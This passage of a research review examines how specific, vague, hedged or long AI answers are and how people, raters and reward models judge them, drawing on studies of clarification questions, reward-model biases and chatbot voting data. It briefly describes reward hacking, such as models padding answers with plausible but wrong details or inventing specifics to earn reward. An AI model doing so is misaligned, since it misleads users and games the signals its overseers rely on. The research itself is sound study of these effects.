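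Hedges helped further when they appeared only on wrong moves, but the researchers needed the answer key to place them. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the hedges fell on wrong moves and 13 on correct ones. People accepted those 13 correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% without the hedge. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model needs some idea of when it is likely to be wrong to hedge usefully, whereas it can describe specifically what it did without knowing whether it was right.

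The participants judged recordings and couldn't affect what happened next. In a live game, some of the mistakes they accepted might have become apparent later. Still, the more specific writing helped people here, and it took a few more words.

### Leaving an ambiguity alone

People don't usually ask each other to clear up every ambiguity. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in the game Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 expressions, such as "that" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. Only one was soon followed by a clarifying question.

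Many of these ambiguities weren't worth resolving. When an architect says "that's perfect", it doesn't matter whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower, because the builder has nothing to fix. In other cases, the builder guessed wrong. One builder heard "now the same thing on the other side", went ahead, and later had to redo a lot of work.

The builders were willing to ask questions in general. The same conversations contained 182 clarifying questions, typically about missing details such as the colour or direction of the blocks, and 218 requests for confirmation. Builders often acted first and then asked "like this?", which is an efficient way to handle ambiguity when the other person can see the result and a mistake is easy to undo.

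Madge and colleagues gave several language models the same points in the conversations. When references to objects were ambiguous, the human builders asked no relevant questions, Llama 3.3 70B asked five, and the other models and prompting methods asked between none and three. In one question, Llama gave the coordinates of two ends and asked which was "the red end". These numbers are tiny, the models are now old, and the prompt required them to ask if an instruction might be unclear. The researchers didn't test whether asking would have improved the building, so the result doesn't show that the models handled ambiguity better than people did.

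Newer models don't often ask for clarification either. In the puzzle game, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least partly well targeted. It asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the Worker had chosen the right one. This difference nearly vanished when text descriptions replaced the images.

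Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, made the missing information harder to overlook. They took 142 factual questions and removed the main thing each one was about, so that a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions.

| Outcome | Full question | Shortened question |
|---|---|---|
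| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the questions were shortened, the error rate among the answers the models attempted rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell slightly, because the models declined to answer a third of the shortened ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it was right on only the full question 97 times and on only the shortened one 20 times.

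The models seldom revealed that they were guessing when they answered shortened questions. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers named an assumed subject or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers to shortened questions contained a hedge 27% of the time, compared with 22% for wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from explaining their assumptions.

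A reader of such an answer is worse off than the architect in Minecraft, who can see the misplaced block. Stating the assumption would partly make up for that. It takes a few words, like the description of the puzzle piece, and the reader has to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

Ordinary scoring also penalizes asking for clarification. Sadi and colleagues' two human raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, contrary to the scoring rules, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels. VanderHoeven and colleagues counted a Builder's request for clarification as a failed move when calculating failure rates. A developer who trains or selects models on scores like these will end up with models that guess instead of asking.

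### What a question costs the user

A clarifying question gives the user something to do before the task can continue, and it can fail because the user never notices it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which people asked chatbots about their own health. In the second, the chatbot answered and also asked about the user's situation, but only one of ten participants answered its questions directly. The others changed the subject, asked for more detail on part of the answer, or corrected the chatbot. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

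The answers in that study tended to be long, with questions appearing in the middle or at the end. Participants skimmed, but when asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. Users' votes also show this preference. A long answer can therefore satisfy people while making it easy to miss a question whose answer would have made the response more relevant.

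The other studies were more favourable to asking. In the first, a chatbot asked questions for at least four turns before it answered, and eight of ten participants preferred it to one that answered immediately. Several compared using it to having a real conversation. All ten answered its questions, probably because there was nothing else on the screen to respond to.

In the largest study, 130 people compared a standard model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a version trained to ask for context. They found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would use next time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms took about five turns with the trained version and just over three with the standard model. The trained version also showed its answer in a separate column beside the questions, so it's unclear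 how much of the benefit came from asking and how much from the layout. People seem willing to answer questions about their health if they see the questions.

The wording of a question also affects how much work it creates. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot that has to find one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a building that has several of them. The robot could ask an open question, such as what colour and material the cabinet is. With the paper's method, it instead looks at several cabinets first, then asks a yes-or-no question about a feature that only some of them have, such as a television on top. One answer can then rule out several cabinets.

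In an online experiment, 20 people looked at a picture of the object and answered both yes-or-no and open questions. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no questions overall. They took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to open questions. People answered 13 yes-or-no questions by pressing a button but had to type answers to 27 open ones. The participants were also volunteers who responded to announcements among the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances. The preference is so lopsided that it would probably hold in a fairer test, but some of it must come from the buttons and the smaller number of questions. In a second experiment, 14 of 20 people preferred getting all the questions together after one long wait, while the others preferred them spread out.

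Kwon and colleagues measured the robot's success only with simulated users. On one set of tasks, the robot found the right object 23.7% of the time when it asked yes-or-no questions and 17.5% of the time when it asked open questions about a similar group of candidates. The simulated users wrote far longer answers to open questions than the real participants, who typically typed a single word. Real users might therefore give the robot even less information when it asks open questions.

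The yes-or-no method depends more on each answer being right, because the robot can't recover the right cabinet after a wrong answer has eliminated it. When the researchers reversed 20% of the answers, the method's success rate fell to 17.1%, about the same as with open questions.

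## Controlled comparisons of specific and vague answers

Researchers can check directly whether a robot found the right cabinet, but most questions that people ask an assistant have no such test, so raters judge the answers instead. Their ratings can show how much vagueness people accept only if the instructions let raters prefer a vague answer, and some well-known rating schemes didn't allow that.

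### How Google's raters labelled specificity

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a way to score it. Raters marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" isn't a specific reply to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of other remarks, but a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

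The second label stops a chatbot from scoring well by giving safe, vague replies. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so GenericBot averaged 35% across the two labels and DialoGPT averaged 51%.

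In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) used both labels for a later Google chatbot and added a third for interesting replies. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" scores 0 for specificity and "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. The longer reply adds almost no information, so the label measures how closely a reply fits the conversation, not how far it narrows down the possibilities.

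LaMDA learned to predict these labels and used its predictions to choose among its own candidate replies, ranking them by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

LaMDA scores each candidate reply by adding three times the probability that it is sensible to the probabilities that it is specific and that it is interesting. Suppose one reply has probabilities of 95%, 20% and 10%, and another has 85%, 90% and 30%. They score 3.15 and 3.75, so LaMDA sends the more specific reply even though it is three times as likely to make no sense. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predicted labels to select 800,000 conversation turns for further training.

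These labels can't measure how much vagueness people tolerate, because the researchers had already decided that specific replies were better. A rater who found "That's nice" pleasant still had to mark it as not specific. The Meena study's most useful evidence on tolerance is its ratings of human replies. Raters judged at least 94% of these sensible, but only 69% specific in a test with fixed prompts and 75% in free conversation, so generic replies are evidently a normal part of conversation.

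In one experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users labelled chatbots' replies and also rated each chatbot overall. One model gave the most specific replies, but users rated another highest for quality, fluency and interest. They were about equally inclined to keep talking to either, so the first model's specificity may have offset some of the other's advantages.

Some later rating schemes don't automatically reward detail. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters place an answer on a scale from succinct to verbose, relative to what the prompt called for. They can therefore record that an answer is long without approving of it, but the label doesn't show whether the extra length comes from repetition or insightful detail.

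### Rewriting an answer twice

A better test varies how vague an answer is and lets people choose between the versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features of model-written text, including vagueness, length and jargon, and compared people's choices with those of preference models.

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, such as smoothing its phrasing. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those changes with the feature under study.

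Under the instructions, the vague version had to be an overview that touched on many aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them. The specific version had to be roughly the same length but go deeper into the most relevant aspect. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific one is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

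Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. The preference models were four reward models and three general models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model rates the version with the exaggerated feature higher. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. The next table shows five invented pairs. A positive score difference means the reward model scored the vague answer higher.

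| Pair | Score difference | Model's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | Vague | Specific |
| 2 | +0.4 | Vague | Specific |
| 3 | +0.1 | Vague | Vague |
| 4 | −0.3 | Specific | Vague |
| 5 | −0.9 | Specific | Specific |

The model's skew is 60% (three of five pairs), and people's is 40%. They disagree on pairs 1, 2 and 4, so miscalibration is also 60%. A model can match people's skew and still disagree with them on most pairs. For example, a model that chose the vague answer only in pairs 1 and 2 would also have a skew of 40%, but would disagree with people on four of the five pairs.

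### The gap on vagueness

The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on slightly more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The general models also favoured vague answers more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people penalise vague statements less when creating training data because such statements are harder to prove wrong. But their own analysis gives this explanation little support, because the correlation between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in a sample of the reward models' training data as in the new pairs. The models therefore don't seem to have simply learned a human preference for vagueness from that data.

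The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and retrained the models to prefer the other answer. They did the same for the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Exaggerated feature | Skew before retraining | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
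|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | About 61% | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, hardly changed. A reward model can therefore recognise good answers without preferring vague ones.

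The human result on vagueness comes from a narrow set of questions. They were about research on language technology, and the researchers chose scientific questions because these call for detailed answers. Someone asking how a field has studied a problem wants names and methods, so an answer with neither has failed.

The three judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague version. They agreed more often than the judges of any other feature. The published agreement rate of 85.7% implies that they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs with a clear majority. This high agreement could mean that the difference in quality was obvious, that the judges shared a view of what a good answer looks like, or both. Readers who knew less about the field might well have liked the broad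 overview.

Layout may also explain part of the gap. In the paper's example of a failure, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. In a separate comparison, reward models picked structured answers 89.5% of the time, so layout may have led some of them to pick the vague answer. But people preferred structured answers about as much, so layout would have pushed the human judges toward the vague answer too.

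Most importantly, "vague" in this study means making many broad claims and few concrete ones. The pairs didn't compare "around 70" with "72", or "the 1890s" with an exact date, and the vague answers didn't need to contain any borderline cases. The rewriting instructions also didn't ask for the added details to be true. The study is good evidence that experts dislike empty generality, but it provides little evidence about whether readers accept an honest approximation. The human check on Goren and colleagues' coarsened answers comes closer to testing this, but it covered only 30 pairs.

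### Longer answers and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited judges online for the length and jargon comparisons, so these results are better evidence about ordinary readers. People chose the lengthened answer 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For the answer with jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Readers evidently dislike precise-sounding vocabulary when it replaces plain words.

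People's preference for shorter answers was less firm than the percentage suggests. The judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would agree 25% of the time, though these judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. This weak agreement may explain why retraining changed how often the reward models chose longer answers but did little to improve their agreement with people. No model can reliably predict the judges' verdict if three other judges would often have reached a different one.

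It's also unclear how much of the added length was padding. The instruction was to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, but the paper's example adds facts, including that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. Some people may have rejected the extra detail rather than padding. Either way, these choices differ from public votes, where longer answers tend to do well.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from content more carefully. In 50 pairs, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. Three judge models favoured the padded answers, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 means no preference. The same models recognised the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs. They evidently detect missing content but still favour length alone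 to some degree.

Attempts to remove this preference for longer answers can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between right and wrong answers to school maths problems. The right answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older reward model was more likely to pick the right answer when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, picked the right answer less often when it was padded and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Training a language model with these reward models would favour brevity even at the expense of correctness.

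### General answers in place of refusals

People are more tolerant of vagueness when the alternative is getting no answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied requests that could be harmless or harmful depending on the user's motive, such as a request for classic jokes from someone who might be writing a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. They had 480 people rate a total of 3,840 responses. Some responses were full answers, some were refusals of one of three kinds, and some gave only general information that was deliberately vague or incomplete, with no mention that anything was missing.

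Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive the researchers had assigned them. General answers came next, and compared with full answers, they lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did.

This is clearer evidence of tolerance than the vagueness study provides, because the raters were members of the public and weren't told to value detail. But they were playing assigned roles, and each judged a response on its own just after reading it. Someone who needed the information might be more annoyed to discover later that the answer left out details the model could have given. By Grice's reasoning, such an answer could also mislead them into thinking the model lacks those details.

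Zheng and colleagues also tested six preference models, which often ranked the general answers below every kind of refusal. Two of the six were reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested. Preference models therefore don't always favour general answers. A broad answer to a scientific question can look comprehensive, while an incomplete answer to a sensitive request may look like neither a proper answer nor a proper refusal. *BiasScope* (2026) reports that a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters favoured specific information even when general information was more relevant. A developer who wants to correct a preference model first needs to check whether it favours general or specific answers to the kinds of questions users will ask.

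### Hedged answers

Preference models that like vague answers might be expected to like hedged ones too, since both can seem cautious. In fact, they tend to mark hedges down. Fein and colleagues compared answers such as "The answer is 12" with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model should rank four kinds of answer in this order, from best to worst:

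1. Correct and direct
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

All five models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

A simple correction reduced this problem. Fein and colleagues averaged the models' internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference between the averages, and removed that component before the models calculated their scores. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers higher on questions where they couldn't.

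The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work with a similar result. Reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases, which suggests the people who supplied the training data disliked expressions of uncertainty. But the models also scored plain statements above those with strengthening phrases, so sounding more certain didn't always raise the score.

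*Style over Substance?* (2026) found much the same when language models reviewed scientific papers. Adding hedges to confident rewrites lowered the scores from all three reviewing models. Adding words that express certainty to the hedged rewrites lowered their scores further, perhaps because the mixture reads oddly. Human reviewers, unlike these models, might value a careful qualification.

Together with the vagueness results, this suggests that some reward models would favour a confident, broad answer over one that gives a specific figure with some doubt. "Exercise supports health" would then score higher than "probably about 150 minutes a week", though only the second gives the reader something to act on. None of these experiments compared these two kinds of answer directly.

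Hedges have shown more benefit for people. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered questions using a model's search answers. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but") made people's own answers more accurate. They also lowered people's confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it, without changing how honest or competent the model seemed. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") had no significant effect on these ratings. A system trained on people's confidence in an answer would therefore learn to drop first-person hedges, even though they made people more accurate.

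A hedge also does little to protect trust once people learn that an answer was wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) varied the confidence shown with a chatbot's answers and then revealed whether each answer was correct. After allowing for the other factors, correctness explained about 46% of the variation in how trust changed, and confidence explained 0.4%. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. If these changes simply add up, a chatbot has to be right about 76% of the time to avoid losing trust. These results favour replacing a doubtful date with a correct year over keeping the date and adding "probably", although the experiment didn't test less specific answers.

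### Correcting one preference can create another

An improved reward model matters only if the language model trained on it gives better answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how a sensible correction can fail at this stage. They trained a small Llama model with a good reward model but subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

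The experiment compared training without a length penalty (λ = 0) to training with penalties of 4 and 8. At the strongest penalty, the model's average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

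Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence are linked, so when a model can no longer gain reward from one, training pushes it toward another. Hedges take up tokens and already lower the score from many reward models, so they are obvious candidates for cutting. An instruction to be brief and precise might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only training.

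They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction worked, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. The trained model will write answers that aren't in the set, so the same score is compatible with success, a shift to another bias, and overcorrection. Developers have to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a model's answers, and then check the results for accuracy and changes in other features.

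The retraining in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* was evaluated on fixed sets, RewardBench and the rewritten pairs, so the steady benchmark score doesn't show how a language model would respond to the new reward. The model might learn to give the concrete facts it knows, but it might also learn that invented details earn the same reward, since the retraining penalised vague answers without checking whether the specific ones were true.

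## What users' votes show about length, hedging and detail

When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers and tried to change nothing else, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. But longer answers tend to win on Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. Users enter any prompt they like, see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and then pick one, call a tie or reject both. These answers aren't edited to differ only in length, so a longer one often contains more information too.

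*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 128,317 of these votes to estimate how much voters care about length, hedging, accuracy and other features. The votes come only from English conversations in mid-2024 and mid-2025, and they cover 105 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The voters chose to visit the site and vote, so their tastes may differ from other people's. Their requests also varied, with about 38% of the prompts asking for information, 19% for help with writing and 13% for code.

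### From votes to win rates

The analysis has four steps:

1. Measure 13 features of each answer, such as its length, its formatting and whether it hedges. A language model, GLM 5.2, also scores its accuracy from 0 to 10.
2. Give each answer a utility, which is a single number for how much a user likes it. This is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight, plus an amount for the model that wrote the answer, minus a penalty for inaccuracy.
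3. Turn utilities into probabilities. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the gap between the two utilities gives the chance of choosing one over the other, through the same formula that preference models use for their scores.
4. Find the weights that best fit the actual votes. The weights can vary from user to user along a bell curve, so each has an average and a standard deviation.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one is a standard deviation longer. The average weight on length is 0.39, so the longer answer wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.39) = 60% of the time. The table lists win rates for other differences, calculated the same way for a user with average tastes and an average prompt.

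| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Difference in utility | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer | +0.39 | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | +0.29 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Contains a table | +0.16 | 54% |
| One standard deviation easier to read | +0.11 | 53% |
| Contains assertive hedging | −0.05 | 49% |
| Contains tentative hedging | −0.10 | 47.5% |

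### Length against accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, so a standard deviation is a ratio of lengths. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more, which suggests a ratio of about three. Making an answer three times as long therefore raises its chance of winning a vote from 50% to 60%, and doubling its length raises it to about 56%.

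Length still matters a lot compared with small errors. Under the scoring rules, an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim gets a 6 or 7. An answer that scores 7 but is a standard deviation longer than a perfect one has a utility 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10 higher, and should beat it about 52% of the time. A model could therefore pad an answer with plausible details, one of them wrong, without losing votes.

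One scored answer shows how this can happen. Someone asked when China's college entrance exam is. The answer correctly gave 7 and 8 June for 2023 and 2024, but wrongly added that the exam is typically on the last Saturday and Sunday of June. GLM 5.2 gave it 5 out of 10. A perfect answer of the same length and style should beat it 62% of the time. Leaving out the general rule would have made the answer shorter and fully correct, but a voter who didn't compare the dates could easily have found the longer version more informative.

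Voters probably care about accuracy more than the 57% suggests, because errors in the accuracy scores make accuracy's effect look smaller. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored a sample of the answers, it agreed with most of the high scores but put only 46% of the middling answers in the middle range. Voters also can't reward accuracy they don't notice. They nearly always rejected answers that were completely wrong, and most of accuracy's estimated effect on votes comes from the bottom of the scale.

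The estimate for length has a different problem, because it includes the benefit of covering more of the question. The same model can write a long answer that covers the whole question and a short one that covers half of it, and the accuracy score doesn't measure helpfulness. Each model has its own term in the equation, so the 60% doesn't simply reflect better models writing longer answers, but those terms don't adjust for differences between one model's answers. This probably explains much of the difference from Bharadwaj and colleagues' result, since they asked for extra length without extra content.

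How much voters prefer longer answers also depends on the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues gave each prompt three scores, based on which features winning answers to similar prompts tend to have. The first score is highest for prompts where winning answers are long and full of lists, tables and bold text. When it is one standard deviation above average, the longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 63%. Accuracy counts for less on these prompts, where a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time. The second score has a larger effect on the preference for length, with the longer answer winning 66% of the time when the score is one standard deviation above average and 53% when it is one below.

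### Hedging

On average, voters slightly dislike hedging. Tentative hedging (words like "probably") lowers an answer's win rate by 2.5 percentage points, and what the study calls assertive hedging lowers it by about one point. Assertive hedging probably covers words that express certainty, since one of the study's instructions for matching a user's taste is to keep claims "measured rather than categorical". If so, voters resemble the reward models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, which scored plain statements above both weakened and strengthened ones.

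Users' tastes vary a lot around the average. For tentative hedging, the estimated bell curve of tastes has a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Zero is therefore 0.33 standard deviations above the mean, so on these figures 37% of users would favour the tentatively hedged answer over an otherwise identical plain one. A user one standard deviation above the mean would choose it 55% of the time, and one standard deviation below, 40%.

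The estimate that 37% of users favour tentative hedging is very uncertain, because the standard deviation of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.14. A rough 95% range for the standard deviation is 0.03 to 0.57, which puts the share of users anywhere from almost none to 43%. The estimate for assertive hedging is more certain. A mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.41 imply that 45% of users favour it, with a range of about 41% to 47%.

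Some of this disagreement may come from the same person wanting different things on different questions. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they can't distinguish a user who always likes hedges from one who wants them on a medical question but not on a recipe. They also used a separate language model to label which answers contained hedging, and its mistakes would affect the estimates.

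The equation gives a hedge the same value whether the answer is right or wrong, so these estimates can't show whether voters preferred a hedged wrong answer to a confident one, the comparison that matters most for training.

### Why vagueness is hard to find in votes

None of the 13 features measures how specific an answer is, or whether its words have borderline cases. In Goren and colleagues' biography of George Cukor, the wrong "4 August 1899" and the less specific "the 1890s" are about equally long and neither contains a hedge, so they differ only in accuracy in the equation. If the wrong date scored 7 for accuracy and the decade 10, the predicted win rate for the decade would be 57%. Many voters would surely choose the exact date, not knowing it was wrong, but the equation has no term for detail.

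A preference for detail could still affect the other estimates. Detailed answers tend to be longer, so part of the weight on length may reflect that preference. An answer that says almost nothing can also get a high accuracy score, because a 10 requires only that every checkable claim be correct. If voters reject such answers for being empty, the estimates will understate how much they value accuracy. The votes are therefore consistent with either a strong dislike of vague answers or near indifference to them.

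### One length for everyone

On the average prompt, only 9% of users would prefer the shorter of two otherwise identical answers, but that share depends heavily on the prompt. When the second prompt score is one standard deviation below average, the average preference for length falls from 0.39 to 0.13. If users' preferences vary as much as they do on the average prompt, a third of users would then prefer the shorter answer. A developer who sets one default length from the overall average will often annoy these users and would hardly notice it in the total votes.

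Fradkin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model knew each user's tastes. They simulated 100 users and turned each user's strongest preferences into up to four instructions, such as to keep answers short or to avoid links. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without the instructions. The predicted win rate for the tailored answers was 68% with the user they were meant for, but 49% with the average user. When the instructions were instead inferred from 40 of a user's earlier choices, they achieved 63% of the gain in utility.

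The win rates for these tailored answers come from the same equation, not from votes. Links account for 42% of the gain, and they raise the win rate whether or not they work. The estimate also assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Still, the difference between 68% and 49% suggests that an instruction to be brief, or to hedge, should depend on what the person asking wants.

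Reward models aren't yet good at judging which answer suits a particular user. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *EVALUESTEER* that reward models given no information about the user preferred verbose and confident wording. When given a full description of a user's values and preferred style, the best models picked the right answer less than 75% of the time, compared with more than 99% when the description contained only relevant information. The study used artificial users and answers.

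### Raters who were told not to reward length

Arena's voters get no instructions, so they can reward length as much as they like, but the raters who made the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had a detailed guide. On the guide's verbosity scale, a succinct answer to a yes-or-no question is "Yes", and a verbose one says yes, restates the question and explains the reason.

According to the guide, verbosity should usually not directly affect which answer a rater prefers. Raters should count irrelevant detail against an answer's clarity and missing information against its completeness. If two answers are otherwise tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

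The preferred answers were still longer on average, by 8.7% for general questions, 10.6% for science, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for questions in languages other than English. Raters may still have followed the guide, because the longer answers may have been more complete. For code, raters also had to check for sufficient comments, which add length.

The raters justified each choice in a sentence or two, and 31% of the justifications contained a word related to length or detail. These words include both "concise" and "thorough", so the figure shows that raters noticed length but not whether they preferred shorter or longer answers. The researchers also counted "vague", but they grouped it with other words such as "confusing" and "repetitive" and gave no separate figure for it.

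Training greatly magnified the small difference in length. The researchers trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones, then tested whether each could pick a correct answer over an incorrect one.

| | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer when both are concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Picks the correct, concise answer over a wrong, long one | 59.8% | 78.3% |
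| Change in answer length after training a language model on it | +238% to +279% | −5% to 0% |

For the last row, they trained Llama 3.3 70B with each reward model and measured the length of its answers on three sets of test questions. With the English reward model, the average answer on one set grew from 1,828 characters to 6,920. Preferred answers in the training data had been at most 19% longer than rejected ones, but the language model could keep gaining reward by writing answers far longer than any the raters had seen.

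Its average score on that set, which GPT-4 Turbo graded, also rose from 8.29 to 9.24. Language models used as judges often give longer answers higher scores, so the rise is weak evidence that people would find the answers better.

In an example from the researchers, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The original model wrote a tune and explained it in a few paragraphs. After training with the English reward model, it also wrote a guide to the notation, a list of software for playing the tune and tips for composing another. The researchers argue that this could help beginners, and that skipping a section is easier than asking a follow-up question. That seems fair for people new to the notation. But participants in Sayres and colleagues' health study skimmed long answers and missed the questions in them, so extra sections can make readers miss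 something they need.

### When a short reply is enough

*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models follow Grice's maxims, using about 376,000 questions posted on Reddit. Three fairly small open models answered each question, and another language model judged whether the answer satisfied each maxim. The answers' main weakness was wordiness, but they mostly satisfied the maxim of quality, which in this audit meant sounding sincere and reliable, not being correct.

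The audit is a rough guide at best. Two people checked the judge's verdicts. On quantity, one agreed with 71% and the other with 82%, but on relevance, one agreed with only 51%. Pawar and colleagues also warn that the maxims reflect Western expectations, so elaboration or hedging that would be polite in another culture can count as a violation. Nobody asked the people who posted the questions how much they wanted to read.

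Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured wordiness more directly with a test called YapBench. It has 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Some are unclear inputs such as "42" or a row of dots, some ask for a single fact, and some ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply they considered correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell". A model's score on a prompt is how many characters longer its answer is than that reply.

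The table shows the median score for each kind of prompt and the average of the three medians, for some of the 76 models tested. All of them were available by the end of 2025.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
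| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the 76 models in the table, was also the briefest. Newer models were somewhat wordier overall, but wordiness correlated only weakly with release date (0.21). GPT-5 added almost nothing when asked for a single fact but wrote a lot when the input was unclear. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash explained the number's role in a comic novel, chemistry, baseball and computing, when a short question would have been enough.

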